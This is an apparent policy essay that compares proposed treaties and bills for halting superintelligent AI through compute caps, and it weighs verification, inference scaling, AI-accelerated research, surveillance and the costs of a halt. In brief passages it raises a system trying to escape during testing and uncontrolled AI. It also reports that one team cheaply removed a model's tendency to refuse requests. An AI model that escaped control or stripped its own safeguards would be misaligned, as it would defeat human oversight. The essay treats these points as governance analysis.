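Defenders of the bill answer that the law already handles vague categories. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the points that many laws depend on experts to interpret their boundaries, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late. The first point is true. Drug regulators, for instance, decide whether a medicine is safe enough without relying on any single number. But they decide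 after trials of the finished drug, and a drug can't try to escape during testing, as a superintelligent system might. The second point is an argument for a rule that takes effect before training, and a compute cap is one of the few rules that can.

The problem is worse between countries. To check a compute cap, Chinese inspectors would need to count American chips and determine how long they ran. To check a capability ban, they would need to test the American model, which Washington would be very unlikely to allow. American inspectors would have the same difficulty in China. A government could refuse in good faith to protect its secrets, so its rival could not tell from a refusal whether the ban had been broken.

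A compute cap can be both too broad and too narrow. It would stop a huge model that only predicted the shapes of proteins, unless the drafters wrote an exception, as MIRI did for medical technology. It would also permit a dangerous model whose developer stayed under the cap by using a better training method or copying from a stronger model.

Jakub Pachocki's proposal that companies stop at common limits on pre-training loss falls between a compute cap and a ban on superintelligence. Loss tracks ability more closely than FLOP does, and a developer can monitor it during training. But two models' losses are comparable only if both developers measure them on the same text. Outsiders also can't calculate loss from the number of chips, so inspectors would need access to the training run.

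A ban on recursive self-improvement is a different kind of compromise because it prohibits an activity. Inspectors could in principle see who or what is designing a company's experiments as the work happens, but someone would still have to decide how much help from AI is too much. The evaluator METR attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI's role in research, yet Reason considers it debatable whether even this would count as "greatly" accelerating research under the bill. If it is unclear whether a measured doubling meets that standard, a regulator would struggle to judge almost any real case.

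MIRI's legal presumption, which makes compute the test for a capability ban, is the best answer so far. The Sanders-Casar bill contains both a capability ban and a compute figure but doesn't connect them. If the bill treated unlicensed training above 10²⁵ operations as an attempt to build superintelligence, prosecutors would have something they could prove. But compute alone is a poor measure of danger, and that objection to compute caps is strongest when exceeding one could mean 20 years in prison.

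## The drafts applied to the same training runs

Miotti and Wasil's treaty and MIRI's agreement both set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but the agreement would let it keep running the current version for decades. Since a draft's cap is a poor guide to its effects, this section applies all the drafts to the same five cases. The times below assume H100s at 40% utilisation, and the rents use Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

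- University run, 5 × 10²¹ FLOP: a computer science department trains a model with 2 billion parameters on about 420 billion tokens. Sixteen chips need nine days, and renting them costs about $3,500.
- Retraining, 2 × 10²³ FLOP: a start-up downloads DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model released before the treaty, and trains it further. This takes 64 chips 90 days and costs $140,000.
- Mid-size run, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP: a company pre-trains a new model with about as much compute as V3. It needs roughly 960 chips for 90 days, at $2.1 million.
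- Frontier run, 10²⁶ FLOP: a leading developer uses about 32,000 chips for 90 days, at $70 million.
- Service: a company answers questions from millions of people with a model that it trained before the treaty, using 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Draft | University run | Retraining | Mid-size run | Frontier run | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Licensed | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
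| TAISC, 2023 | Free | Banned | Banned | Banned | Unclear |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Free | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed | Unclear |
| PauseAI, 2025 | Licensed | Banned | Banned | Banned | Unclear |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Free | Unclear | Unclear | Licensed | Unclear |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Free | Unclear | Unclear | Licensed | Unclear |
| MIRI, November 2025 | Free | Banned | Banned | Banned | Reported |

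"Licensed" means the developer needs permission or must accept outside oversight. The table covers only ordinary companies and universities; TAISC's joint laboratory could still do the retraining and the mid-size run. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty sets no threshold, so its row assumes the safety institutes would choose one between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, in line with most of the earlier proposals.

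### The university run

Only two of the drafts would burden the university. Its run is five times Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold, so the department would have to show that it follows its government's rules, unless it pointed out that the threshold covers only 32-bit operations. PauseAI suggests that an international agency approve the training of any model above about 1 billion parameters. The university's model has 2 billion, so its $3,500 experiment would need approval.

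MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, but its draft would let the department go ahead with the run without reporting it. If the department used 64 of the chips to finish in just over two days, the run would still need no report, but the chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

### The retraining

The retraining uses a fifteenth as much compute as the mid-size run, but the same four drafts ban both. They ban the retraining for different reasons. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the start-up may not possess V3. The new training alone exceeds TAISC's limit of 10²³ FLOP and is twice MIRI's cap on post-training. PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't apply, but V3 scored 88.5% on the MMLU exam, so a retrained version would almost certainly exceed PauseAI's limit of 86%. PauseAI would allow the training if the start-up could guarantee safety, which nobody currently can.

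The mid-size run breaks PauseAI's rule in the same way, because V3 reached that score with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024 and methods have improved since.

*A Narrow Path* requires a licence because the retraining would make V3 more capable. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* counts compute recursively, so the result depends on which model the start-up chooses. With V3's original training included, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ at which Aguirre would ask for estimates. If the start-up had chosen Llama 3 405B, the total would be 3.8 × 10²⁵ and the start-up would have to report. It might also have to register the model if the model were strong in two of three respects (autonomy, generality and intelligence), which is hard to know in advance.

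*Thomson* (2026) describes two models made by continual learning (further training of an existing model). The smaller took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and the larger 4.6 × 10²³. The developers concluded that neither model falls under the EU's stricter rules, which have a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but MIRI's agreement would have prohibited both.

The same developers also changed the values of an earlier model with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 49 hours on a single Nvidia B200 chip. That work included a 15-minute trial, on eight chips, of a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. MIRI's reporting threshold is about 80 times the compute used for all of this work. A limit on post-training can therefore stop someone from making an old model much more capable, but not from removing its safeguards.

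### Speed limits in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* looks lenient on total FLOP alone. Koopmanschap and Barten list its thresholds as a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP and a ban above 10²⁷, the same as Aguirre's. Under these thresholds, the mid-size run would be unrestricted.

But ControlAI's draft also limits speed, requiring a licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and banning anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Those are the top speeds of about 100 and 10,000 H100s. The mid-size run uses 960 chips, so it needs a licence after all. The same run on 100 chips would take about two years and five months.

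ControlAI's upper limit on training speed matters even more for the frontier run. If it applies to a cluster's peak speed, a developer could use at most 10,000 H100s, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about nine and a half months instead of three. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly eight years, so hardly any developer would ever reach the cap on total compute. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3 405B in 2024, which would have exceeded the speed limit even though the run used only a twenty-sixth of the permitted total compute.

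The word "licensed" may also be generous to *A Narrow Path*, since the frontier model probably couldn't pass its safety case.

### The service

Only two of the seven drafts make clear whether the service would be allowed, the case that would affect the most people. Miotti and Wasil's draft bans the use of any system above its cap. MIRI's draft permits it, but the operator must declare its chips and show inspectors that it isn't training anything large on them.

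The other drafts leave the answer to officials. PauseAI's agency would approve new deployments, but PauseAI doesn't explain whether products already on sale need approval. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan require safety cases but don't settle whether older products are exempt. Aguirre's limit on running speed wouldn't settle this either, because it applies to each system separately. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would probably subject the company to audits of its security and governance. TAISC's limits, as Scholefield and colleagues describe them, concern model development.

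The Compute Pause Button also gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling, and the Sanders-Casar bill would use the same figure as a temporary ceiling. Either ceiling would stop the frontier run but not the mid-size run.

### How many models are above each threshold

Companies have become more secretive about training compute, and the most detailed counts date from mid-2025:

- Above 10²³ FLOP: at least 324 models, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).
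- Above 10²⁴: between 50 and 100, according to Scher and colleagues.
- Above 10²⁵: 33 that Epoch AI could identify, and 22 more that it couldn't rule out.
- Above 10²⁶: three with published estimates. They are Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4.

The numbers for the end of 2026 are estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the British research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If growth has been steady since mid-2025, there are now about 55 to 85. If the number of models above 10²⁴ FLOP grew at the same rate, it is now between 80 and 260. That range is wide because both the starting count and the growth rate are uncertain.

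Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The conservative figure now looks closest. The main projection assumed that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models were trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP also supports the conservative figure.

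Regulators would have more cases to handle than these counts suggest. Epoch AI counts V3 and R1 as one model, whereas MIRI would apply a separate limit to R1's post-training. Small models are also easy to miss, and Epoch AI warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, the true number of models could easily be four times its projection.

### What 10²⁴ FLOP buys in 2026

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. OpenAI reported that it nearly matched the company's o4-mini reasoning model on the main reasoning tests. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with August 2025 methods, and would produce a model roughly as good as gpt-oss-120B. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the run is equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would be considerably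 better.

A developer at the 10²⁴ cap could train a capable reasoning model today, though one well behind the current frontier, as MIRI expected.

Under MIRI's agreement, people could keep using GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but could not train one as good under the cap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, matching the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI gives no training compute for GLM-5.3 but estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, from 2024, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

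### How much each draft would stop

Miotti and Wasil's treaty would ban the most models. By the estimates above, about 80 to 260 would become illegal to use or possess, surely including almost every popular chatbot. Smaller models trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP would remain legal but regulated, and nobody has counted them.

TAISC would allow only its own laboratory to train new models above 10²³ FLOP. This rule would have covered at least 324 of the models that existed by May 2025, most of them far from the frontier.

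MIRI's agreement would end frontier development but would not withdraw any product. It would also greatly affect ordinary developers. If 324 models were above 10²³ FLOP and 50 to 100 of those were above 10²⁴, then 224 to 274 were between the two thresholds. Under the agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector would have had to approve each of those runs in person, as well as the runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, which are probably more numerous.

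PauseAI's FLOP limit would have covered only the 33 identified models, but its exam-score limit would have covered V3 and presumably many others. As methods improve, smaller training runs can reach 86% on the exam, so the score limit would soon account for most of the models covered.

The cap on total training compute in the Aguirre and ControlAI proposals would not have banned any model known today, since even Grok 4 used about half of it. Both proposals would require licences or reports for the 55 to 85 models above 10²⁵ FLOP if developers trained them again, a manageable number for a regulator. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not stop any training runs on the day it took effect.

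### Who decides, and who can leave

A government deciding whether to sign would also want to know who could change the rules and how it could get out.

| | Miotti and Wasil | PauseAI | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each government, then a future agency | An international agency | National safety institutes | National authorities | The United States and China |
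| Who has a veto | Probably every party, until the agency exists | A large enough coalition, over superhuman systems | Each government, over a pause at home | Perhaps any two of five governments, over chips | Either of the two |
| Who is exempt | Nobody | Anyone who can guarantee safety | Nobody, ideally including the military | Nobody above the caps | Approved projects, by purpose |
| How the threshold moves | Annual review, then the agency | No procedure | The institutes revise it | An international agency can lower it | The technical body proposes changes, and its head can make them for 30 days |
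| Non-parties | No rule | Meant to include every country | Trade and shared benefits to attract them | Chips with outside controls | No AI chips, and possibly force |
| Duration and exit | Until ASI is shown to be safe; six months' notice | Until safety is guaranteed; no exit terms | A pause lasts while the risk is unacceptable | The United States may drop its request if others don't follow | No end date; 12 months' notice and surrender of large clusters |

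TAISC and *A Narrow Path* are the two proposals that would let an international institution carry out training runs forbidden to others. TAISC would allow them for its joint laboratory, up to a ceiling, and *A Narrow Path* would allow them for GUARD.

The main attraction of Miotti and Wasil's treaty is that every party has the same rights, but this is partly because they put off deciding who would run it. MIRI did decide who would run its treaty, but nearly every country would dislike the choice.

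MIRI's draft is also much harsher than the others on countries that stay out. Scher and colleagues would require parties to get authorisation before selling a non-party any "advanced" chip, defined as one made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That includes the processors in modern phones and laptops, so a non-party might need the coalition's permission to import ordinary electronics components. Companies from non-parties could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, although Scher and colleagues mention ending this too if necessary. The threat of these restrictions is probably strong enough to bring in most countries, but it would give the two Council members a lot of power over industries unrelated to AI.

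### Two rankings

The drafts can be ranked by how much they would restrict developers and users, or by how much power, information and equipment a government would have to give up. Both rankings involve some judgement.

| Rank | Strictness towards developers and users | Demands on governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miotti and Wasil | MIRI |
| 2 | MIRI | *A Narrow Path* |
| 3 | TAISC | TAISC |
| 4 | PauseAI | PauseAI |
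| 5 | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
| 6 | Aguirre | Miotti and Wasil |
| 7 | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |

The MIRI and TAISC drafts are similarly strict. TAISC's limit for developers outside its laboratory is a tenth of MIRI's cap, but the laboratory itself could exceed that cap by a factor of 25, and MIRI's draft also restricts research. *A Narrow Path* is the hardest to rank. It would be the second strictest if regulators refused every safety case for a general model.

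Koopmanschap and Barten provide some evidence for the second ranking. They sort the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals into 34 kinds, such as on-site inspectors, chip registries and satellite surveillance. MIRI's agreement includes 26 of them, *A Narrow Path* ten and Aguirre's plan eight. These counts measure only breadth, and a government gives up far less by accepting a chip registry than by admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres. *A Narrow Path* ranks second mainly because of GUARD, under which governments would have to hand over their most advanced AI work and prohibit their own companies from competing.

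Miotti and Wasil's treaty drops from first to sixth. Its rules for developers are the strictest of all, but a state that didn't intend to comply could sign it fairly comfortably, because a government would only have to pass those rules into law, report the locations of its large groups of chips, run emergency drills and promise to negotiate about inspections.

The MIRI draft moves the other way because it is lenient towards existing models. Governments have to admit inspectors to data centres where legal work continues, because the inspectors can't simply confirm that the chips are gone. Destroying the chips would require far fewer inspectors, but governments would lose far more AI.

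The second ranking leaves out economic losses. Including them would move Miotti and Wasil's treaty back near the top for the United States and China, whose companies would lose almost all their main AI products.

The ranking also depends on the country. People in a country with no large AI developers would lose access to chatbots under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, but their government would have the same rights as the United States and China. Under MIRI's agreement they would keep the chatbots, but their government would have to accept any amendment that the United States and China agreed on.

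## Objections to all the drafts, and the replies

Negotiators could fix many faults in the drafts, for example by counting 16-bit operations, adding withdrawal terms or giving smaller countries a vote. Redrafting would not resolve other objections, because they concern whether training compute is the right thing to limit, whether governments would keep to the limit, and whether the benefits of a halt would outweigh its drawbacks.

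### A crude measure

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) made the fullest case that compute is a poor measure of danger. Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, pointed out that small models routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Developers had learned to get more from each operation by cleaning their data and improving models after pre-training. Hooker also argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over any other.

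Parameter counts exaggerate the gap in training compute between those two models, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N × D rule, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10²³, a fivefold difference. But this makes the example worse for the drafts, because a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned Falcon and allowed Llama, the better model.

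Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use it only as a first filter. They would also allow precautions based on compute alone, if regulators could lift those that proved unnecessary.

This argument works well for a reporting threshold but is weak for a cap, because a ban on training models above 10²⁴ FLOP would also prevent anyone from examining such a model and finding that the precaution was unnecessary.

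Al Ramiah and colleagues make an argument that suits a cap better. Aviation regulators can measure risk because they have decades of accident records, but AI systems are new and opaque, and tests can find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. A limit on compute also guards against dangers nobody thought of. This argument supports having some limit but doesn't help negotiators choose between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, so Hooker's objection that the numbers are arbitrary still stands.

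Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that follows a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. That could work for reporting, but a ban based on a percentile would keep tightening at a speed nobody had chosen. If governments prohibited training above the level that separates the top tenth of last year's models from the rest, every legal model next year would be below that level, and the next cap would be lower still. An index that includes performance also can't be calculated until the model has been trained. Hooker is right that compute is a poor measure of danger, but she doesn't offer one that a rival government could check before training begins.

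### Gains that come after training

The link between training compute and capability has weakened further since Hooker wrote. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* describes how more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer replaced larger pre-training runs.

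Drafters can count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Dalrymple and Aguirre would include it in a model's total, and MIRI proposes a separate cap on further training of old models. The compute that models use to generate answers is much harder to limit by treaty.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, set out the problem early in 2025. In Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the benefit of longer thinking appears as a rule of thumb:

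effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, exactly at MIRI's cap, gets 10,000 times the usual compute for each answer, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

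Ord warns against relying too much on this formula. Extra thinking helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute. Raising that limit took research, but the research was progressing quickly. OpenAI had already shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

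It also takes a lot of computing time. If one chip produces an ordinary answer in one second, it needs 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to produce the amplified answer. The owner of 16 chips, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could get about 138 amplified answers a day. That is far too few to run a business, but it might be enough for a small group with one hard problem. A company with 100,000 chips could get 864,000 amplified answers a day from a model it was legally allowed to run.

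These costs are also falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability drops fast. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. For a treaty, this means that the same number of unmonitored chips can do more every year.

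Ord doubts that a treaty could also count the compute a model uses to answer queries, because the limit would then depend on how people use the model, and officials would have to regulate uses as well as models. As a compromise, he suggests covering models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus smaller ones above perhaps 10²⁴ that have had the post-training needed to benefit from long thinking. He admits that this gives up some of the clarity that made compute an attractive measure.

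*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models, fifteen of which use technology that a major provider already has in production. Ansari rated them against different kinds of adversary and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, which is the kind of adversary a treaty has to worry about. The ratings are one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five), but the conclusion is plausible, since a state can control the provider, the data centre and the records.

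The inference objection is therefore stronger than Hooker's, and most drafts don't answer it. Aguirre's limit on running speed is the best attempt, but it would still let a company run a million separate copies of a legal model.

### When existing models can do the research

Scher and colleagues concede that a limit on training isn't enough once an AI can substantially automate AI development. They doubted that the models of 2025 had reached that point, but evidence from the end of 2026 suggests that AI has since partly reached it.

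The evaluator METR measures models by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In its original results, the horizon of the best models doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results on 20 November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, and reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

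METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

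Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design in October, a skill that lies between writing code and choosing what to study. A model received one of eight open-ended AI research problems and decided which experiments to run. A fixed coding agent carried them out, so the model's programming skill did not affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 or last 120 hours. The benchmark compared 20 models with 24 human experts, using the best human attempt at each problem.

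| Result | TasteVal |
|---|---|
| Best model, Opus 5.5 | Needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than the best expert for the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) |
| Cost of a run | About a thirtieth of an expert's |
| Doubling time of this efficiency, 2023 to December 2025 | 14 months |
| Doubling time since December 2025 | 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) |
| Doubling time by final score | 14.6 months, with no recent change |

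The last row is a reason for caution. Models now reach a good result much faster, but the quality of the final result has improved at its old pace. The benchmark also gives models the problems, so it doesn't test whether they can find one worth solving.

The compute budget matters more to a treaty than the score. At 40% utilisation, 40 hours on one H100 is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of MIRI's reporting threshold. Sixteen unmonitored chips could complete nearly ten such projects a day. No draft's limit on training would cover these projects, and only a ban on the research itself, like MIRI's, would make them illegal.

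METR has also tried to measure the effect on real research. In its small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it shows how fast the tools are improving but not how much they help in total.

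METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributes most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and both organizations say much of the evidence has several plausible readings.

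If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, and progress stayed that fast under a treaty, efficiency would rise ninefold each year instead of threefold. A run of 10²² FLOP, which MIRI's proposal would leave unmonitored, would then match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years instead of four. The doubling might not continue under a treaty, because a small secret project would lack Anthropic's unreleased models and enormous clusters for experiments.

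Scher and colleagues' condition is partly met. AI can do a large share of the coding and experimental design, but people still seem better at deciding what is worth doing. A draft that limits only training runs, such as TAISC or PauseAI's proposal, would now leave a powerful source of progress legal. MIRI's draft still covers it, but only through the research ban, which its drafters find the hardest part to verify.

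### Whether rivals would sign, and keep to it

PauseAI describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in a 2026 essay that this description makes an agreement look harder to reach than it is.

He imagines two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if your rival does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world is about halfway between the one you would lead and the one your rival would lead. You do better to rush if your rival does, but if your rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%.

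Suppose a government values a world it leads at 1, extinction at 0 and a world its rival leads at *r*. With the rival holding back:

- rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2

Holding back is the better choice whenever *r* is above about 0.11, so a government would prefer to race alone only if it thought a rival-led world nearly worthless. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. Carlsmith concludes that announcing that the other side will surely cheat can cause it to cheat.

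The result depends on both governments believing in the danger. If a government put the risk from its own superintelligence at 10%, the same as the risk after a joint slowdown, rushing would be worth 0.9 and it would race whatever its rival did. Carlsmith accepts this. President Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that at least one of the two governments whose agreement MIRI's draft needs thinks this way.

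Preventing cheating is harder than getting states to sign. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, questioned them and checked the equipment could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That argument is persuasive for sites that inspectors know about. Carlsmith worries more about research on better algorithms, which needs no distinctive building. He compares the problem to that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective verification and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret weapons programme for years.

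Using the estimate by Ho and colleagues, he calculates that a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow that work, and AI would probably speed it up. He concludes that a large coalition monitoring compute could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building something catastrophic, but that secret research might defeat a halt lasting several decades.

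Carlsmith also raises a difficulty that the drafters have mostly overlooked. If a treaty lets anyone proceed, somebody has to judge whether the next step is safe, and the judge has to see the developer's methods. A neutral regulator can do this inside one country, but there is no neutral party between the United States and China, so whatever the inspectors learn may reach the other government and any secret project it runs.

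Inspections could reveal secret training methods to rivals, and this risk is especially high under MIRI's draft because American and Chinese inspectors would both review every run above 10²² FLOP. The draft's list of permitted techniques would reduce the risk, because approved runs would use only known methods. But many existing methods are known only inside one company, and putting one on the list would reveal it to everybody, which would hurt the leading country most.

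Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. They also concede that the agreement might fail, and that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to discuss the related risk that restraint could help an authoritarian country gain lasting dominance. A freeze that no country violated would avoid this, but one that countries could secretly violate would favour whichever government was better at keeping secrets.

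On present evidence, a treaty among governments that share MIRI's fears could probably last for some years. The drafts offer much less to a government that signs for other reasons.

### Surveillance and power

People who favour regulating compute were among the first to warn that it could centralise control over an increasingly important technology. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) emphasises this danger and proposes limiting the rules to specialised AI chips to spare consumers. MIRI's draft goes beyond specialised AI chips and restricts sales to non-parties of any chip as advanced as those in modern phones.

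Carlsmith's version of the objection distinguishes between stopping a technology and controlling it. The American aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it doesn't build any, so this power doesn't give it an air force. Stopping and controlling would be harder to separate in an international AI regime because there is no neutral body, and plans for a single joint project like MAGIC or GUARD would combine them on purpose. He is most worried by plans in which one country or coalition uses AI-based military superiority to impose restraint on everyone else.

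Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was working on better algorithms would be extremely frightening, more so than anything needed to track chips. If models become dangerous to run, governments would have to monitor their use as well. A training run is one large job by one identifiable customer, but inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, and Ansari notes that monitoring them directly affects users' privacy. Each step towards answering the inference objection therefore strengthens the surveillance objection.

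Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse some of the tools in their agreement, including centralised data centres, monitored training and monitoring of researchers, but they argue that the AI race is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made, with very little public oversight. They add that governments already conduct surveillance, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers, shared control and transparency would limit abuse.

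The reply is strongest for readers who think companies will succeed in controlling superintelligence. MIRI doesn't expect them to. If the race is likely to produce an uncontrolled AI, the danger of ten all-powerful executives mostly disappears, and the comparison is between new state powers and extinction. MIRI would still favour the treaty. But for someone who thinks both dangers are small, say 2% each, neither version of the argument gives much reason to support the treaty, and they would still have to live under its surveillance.

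The comparison also leaves out the fact that an agreement lasting decades gives every future leader in Washington and Beijing a chance to misuse such power, whereas a company might gain it once. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, so that powers lapse unless governments renew them, but MIRI's draft does neither. A sunset clause would make the agreement safer for citizens but easier to abandon, so a regime meant to outlast several governments can't easily include one.

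### The cost of waiting

A halt would also delay any benefits of advanced AI. MIRI's draft would let people keep using today's models, and Aguirre hopes that narrow tools can deliver most of the other benefits, though Carlsmith guesses that people would have to give up more than Aguirre expects. Some critics would rather build defences and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be cheap and impractical to defend against. They add that even where defences eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while.

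The best argument for a short halt comes from a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Carlsmith discusses at length. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend and improve people's lives, everyone who dies during a halt loses that benefit. Counting only people alive now, Bostrom finds that a slowdown of a few years at most is usually worthwhile, even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence is 99%. This finding depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk.

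The table uses a simple version of the calculation to show how far the AI risk must fall by the end of a halt to justify the wait. This version assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the background risk, and it leaves out the ordinary years people live in the meantime. Carlsmith puts the average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%, based on roughly 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, and Bostrom uses 2.5%. The last row replaces individual death with Carlsmith's 0.1% yearly chance that some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation.

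| Yearly background risk | AI risk starts at 10%: 5-year halt | 10%: 20-year halt | AI risk starts at 50%: 5-year halt | 50%: 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual death, 0.75% | Below 6.5% | Never pays off | Below 48% | Below 42% |
| Individual death, 2.5% | Never pays off | Never pays off | Below 43% | Below 17% |
| End of civilisation, 0.1% | Below 9.5% | Below 8.2% | Below 49.7% | Below 49% |

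MIRI often argues from a 10% chance of extinction, which it calls unacceptable. At that level of risk, a 20-year halt like ControlAI's would be against the interests of the average person alive today, even if it eliminated the AI risk. It would still be worthwhile for humanity's future if it reduced the risk by about two percentage points. Most people care about their descendants and, like Carlsmith, would reject a calculation that leaves them out. He expects at least several years of restraint to be worthwhile, because the first years of extra safety research should reduce the risk fastest.

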